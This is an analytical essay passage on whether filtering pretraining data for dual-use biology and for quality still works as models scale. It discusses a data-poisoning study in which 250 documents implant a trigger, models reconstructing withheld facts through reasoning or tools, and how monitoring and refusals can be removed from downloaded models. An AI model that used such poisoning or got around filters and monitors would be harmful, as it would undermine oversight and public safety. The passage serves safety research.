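If learning withheld knowledge depended on the number of documents a model saw rather than their percentage of the corpus, a filter that works on a small corpus could fail on a large one. If 1% of the corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered dealt with dual-use biology, their blocklist missed about 80,000 of those documents. At the same rates, it would miss about 1.6 million in a corpus 20 times as large. A developer would need to reduce the number of missed documents as the corpus grew, and a filter that missed the same percentage would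 not do that.

But learning a trigger is different from learning virology, because all 250 documents taught the same simple association, while virology papers that a filter missed would each teach different facts, many of them only once. Training on 100 documents wasn't enough to teach the trigger, which is mildly reassuring, though a fact that fits what a model already knows may take fewer repetitions than an arbitrary link to gibberish. The larger models also didn't need fewer documents than the smaller ones. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples but also train on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, and the two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

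Researchers could test knowledge directly by adding papers on a withheld subject to a filtered corpus, a few hundred at a time, and training models of several sizes on each version. The results would show how many papers a filter can miss before a model learns the subject, and whether that number falls as models grow.

### A filtering result that reversed with size

Developers also filter web text for quality, and researchers have seen a small-scale result about this filtering reverse. Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half the text, and the strictest, which reproduces the DCLM-Baseline training set, kept 2.1%. They trained models of various sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times.

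The smallest models, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered text if they were trained for long enough. A developer who tested only the smallest models would have chosen the wrong corpus for the larger ones.

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, using one of the stricter filters. They predict that a full archive of 240 trillion tokens could start to outperform its filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, around 2,000 times Grok 4's compute. Their results therefore don't imply that developers of current frontier models should stop filtering for quality.

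Their result also isn't evidence that safety filters will stop working. They measured how well models predicted three collections of fairly clean text, and did not test dangerous knowledge or refusals. A safety filter is supposed to make the model worse at something, whereas a quality filter fails if the model ends up worse at its general task. The stricter quality filters also removed 87% to 98% of the sample, while the strictest biology filter removed less than 10% of the documents. Developers could eventually drop quality filters and keep safety filters while losing little data, though the safety filters would then have to search far more text.

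Another experiment is more worrying for safety filters. Mohri and colleagues added pages with the words in random order. These pages made the smallest models worse, but models with 330 million parameters, given enough training, learned something useful from most of the mixtures that included them. A model can still learn from a scrambled page which words tend to occur together. If larger models are better at learning from damaged text, they may also learn more from the fragments that a document filter leaves behind. Rathi and Radford saw no sign of this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and document filtering was still becoming more effective with size at that scale.

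### What the small studies leave out

Even if a pretraining trend continues up to frontier models, it could still mislead, because frontier developers do much more after pretraining than the small studies did. The small chat models learned mainly from sample conversations, and in some cases from pairs of better and worse answers. None of the main studies used reinforcement learning. In one of Baines and colleagues' models, reinforcement learning greatly weakened the effect of the charter documents. Its absence from the main studies matters most for claims that pretraining can give a model lasting good habits.

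Frontier models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The hidden-city experiment showed that a model could piece together a censored fact without any written reasoning. A model that can write thousands of words first might reconstruct more, including facts it could never recall directly. Rathi and Radford think this gives the defender an advantage, because a monitoring program has much more to detect when a model has to work out withheld knowledge step by step. That helps a company that runs the model on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded the model can run it without the monitor.

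Search tools weaken the case further, because the biology-filtered models could already use a passage in the prompt about a subject missing from their training. A frontier model with search tools can find such passages itself, compare them and run calculations on the results. The filtering experiments measured what models knew when they had only the prompt, so they are weak evidence of what a frontier model could do with these tools and a few hours of research.

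Frontier developers may also find it harder to label their data. Rathi and Radford point out that the models they used to identify medical text were far more capable than the ones they trained. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to do the labeling. This may not matter for a familiar subject like virology, which an older model can recognize well enough, but it could matter more for text that contributes to a dangerous skill in ways only a more capable model would notice.

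### What developers say they filter

Most frontier companies already include basic filtering of pretraining data among their safety measures, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. Frontier models could therefore, in principle, supply the missing evidence.

OpenAI gave a little more detail in 2025 about gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. In the model card, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI reports that it reused an existing filter to remove harmful content from the pretraining data, especially dangerous knowledge about biology. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers on the biology-filtering study, complained to Fortune that the large companies keep their pretraining secret. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it,"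 she said. She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues (2025) found a filter ineffective on gpt-oss. This is the closest thing to a test of whether the biology result transfers to a much more capable model, and taken at face value it counts against transfer. But Casper and colleagues suspect that the effect of filtering depends on how a developer does it, and they add that model cards often omit how much data was removed and how much compute the filtering took. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether filtering failed because the model was large or because the filter was weak.

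Anthropic has published an experiment in more detail, but Chen and colleagues describe the size of their models only as "medium", so their results can't be placed on a scaling curve. They also don't state that any released Claude model used the filter.

### A dispute about Anthropic's experience

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, later explained publicly why the company decided against relying on filtering to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that filtering's main attraction is that nobody can trick or steal dangerous knowledge out of a model that never had it. But he wrote that removing only text directly about such weapons had fairly little effect on what the models could do, and that removing more had mixed results. To do better, Anthropic would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less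 useful to scientists.

Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering what the tools returned, but this didn't give it enough assurance. The company prefers classifiers that check conversations for signs of misuse, partly because it can update them when someone finds a new attack. Wei left open whether filtering might suit other subjects better, such as research on how to control AI systems, where removing the material would harm ordinary users less.

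When someone quoted Wei's account in an online forum, one of the researchers behind the biology filter replied that he welcomed it but thought it left out too much to settle the question. He asked how thorough Anthropic's filter was, how much harmless knowledge the models had lost, and whether the company had replaced the deleted documents with safe ones on related subjects. In his own team's work, extra text on general biology had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. He also asked whether Anthropic had tested its models with exam questions or realistic tasks, and whether it had run these experiments at all or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

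The two sides may have measured different things. The biology filter brought a 7-billion-parameter model close to chance on one set of exam questions. According to another participant in the discussion, Anthropic wanted to keep a capable model with access to tools below the level at which its own policy requires stricter safeguards. A filter could easily achieve the first result without achieving the second. The same participant said that Anthropic had already filtered some weapons text from Claude Opus 4's training data without bringing the model clearly below that level.

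Another participant made a more general argument against filtering, which was that even a perfect filter would leave a model able to look up what the filter removed. To prevent that, a developer has to either train the model not to misuse its tools or monitor how it uses them. The participant concluded that a developer who can do either reliably no longer needs the filter.

The argument is fairly strong for a company that controls access to its model, although a filter could still limit the damage when monitoring fails. It is much weaker for models that anyone can download, since users can remove the monitoring and train away the refusals. The biology researcher made this point in his reply and also suggested that a company could offer most users a filtered model and give registered scientists a version that includes the missing knowledge.

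The most prominent advocates of filtering don't claim it will work indefinitely. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of brief forum posts, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while, then fail as models become more capable. For downloadable models, he wants more research on methods that would stop a model from learning dangerous material later or reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt. O'Brien and Wei are therefore closer on the question of transfer than their dispute suggests, and they disagree mainly about how useful filtering can be in the meantime.

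### Tests that developers could run in midtraining

A full scaling study of filtering would settle more than this kind of argument can. The biology researcher said that his organisation, EleutherAI, and Geodesic Research wanted to run one but lacked the compute. A participant in the same discussion estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens would cost about $20,000. Cost rises in proportion to compute, so by that estimate a matched pair of models, each trained with 100 times as much compute, would cost around $4 million. Training both would still take less than 1% of the compute used to train Grok 4.

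Researchers can study some questions with less compute through midtraining, where they take a large model that has finished most of its pretraining and change only the last part of the data. Souly and colleagues did something similar for their language-switching attack. They took Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, from halfway through its training and continued for up to 300 steps, about 0.2% of the full run, with poisoned text mixed in. This let them try many mixtures that would have taken too much compute to test from scratch.

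The shortcut suits experiments that add something new. Tice and colleagues got much of the benefit of their aligned documents by adding them only in midtraining, so a developer could test the same documents on a far larger model, preferably with reinforcement learning afterwards. Li and colleagues' safety reflections would also be fairly easy to add late. Their comparison suggests that reflections work less well when they are first introduced in post-training, and a midtraining test would show whether a large model needs them from the start.

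Researchers could use invented facts to test inference from safe text in the same way. A large model can't have read about the drugs in MedSafetyWorld unless the published corpus is in its training data. Researchers could therefore generate new names, add only the safe statements in midtraining, and check whether larger models are better at inferring the unsafe ones. By varying the number of documents that mention each drug, they could also measure how many missed documents a model of each size needs.

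Midtraining can't show what would happen if a large model had never read about biology, because the model has already read about it by then. Rathi and Radford also found that delaying loss masking until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, measured by compute slowdown, in models of up to 521 million parameters. So if a midtraining filter had little effect on a frontier model, that would be almost no evidence about how well filtering from the beginning would work.

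A developer could avoid this by filtering out the subject from the beginning and adding it back later. Rathi and Radford think restoring dual-use material this way would be reasonably efficient for a developer, though still expensive for an attacker. The developer would pay for one filtered pretraining run, then put one copy of the model through midtraining with the subject and another through midtraining without it. The same arrangement has already been proposed for giving scientists a separate version. If both copies received the same post-training, the developer would have a matched pair at frontier scale for little more than the price of one model. It could leave the subject out of both models' refusal training and test whether either refused dangerous questions about it.
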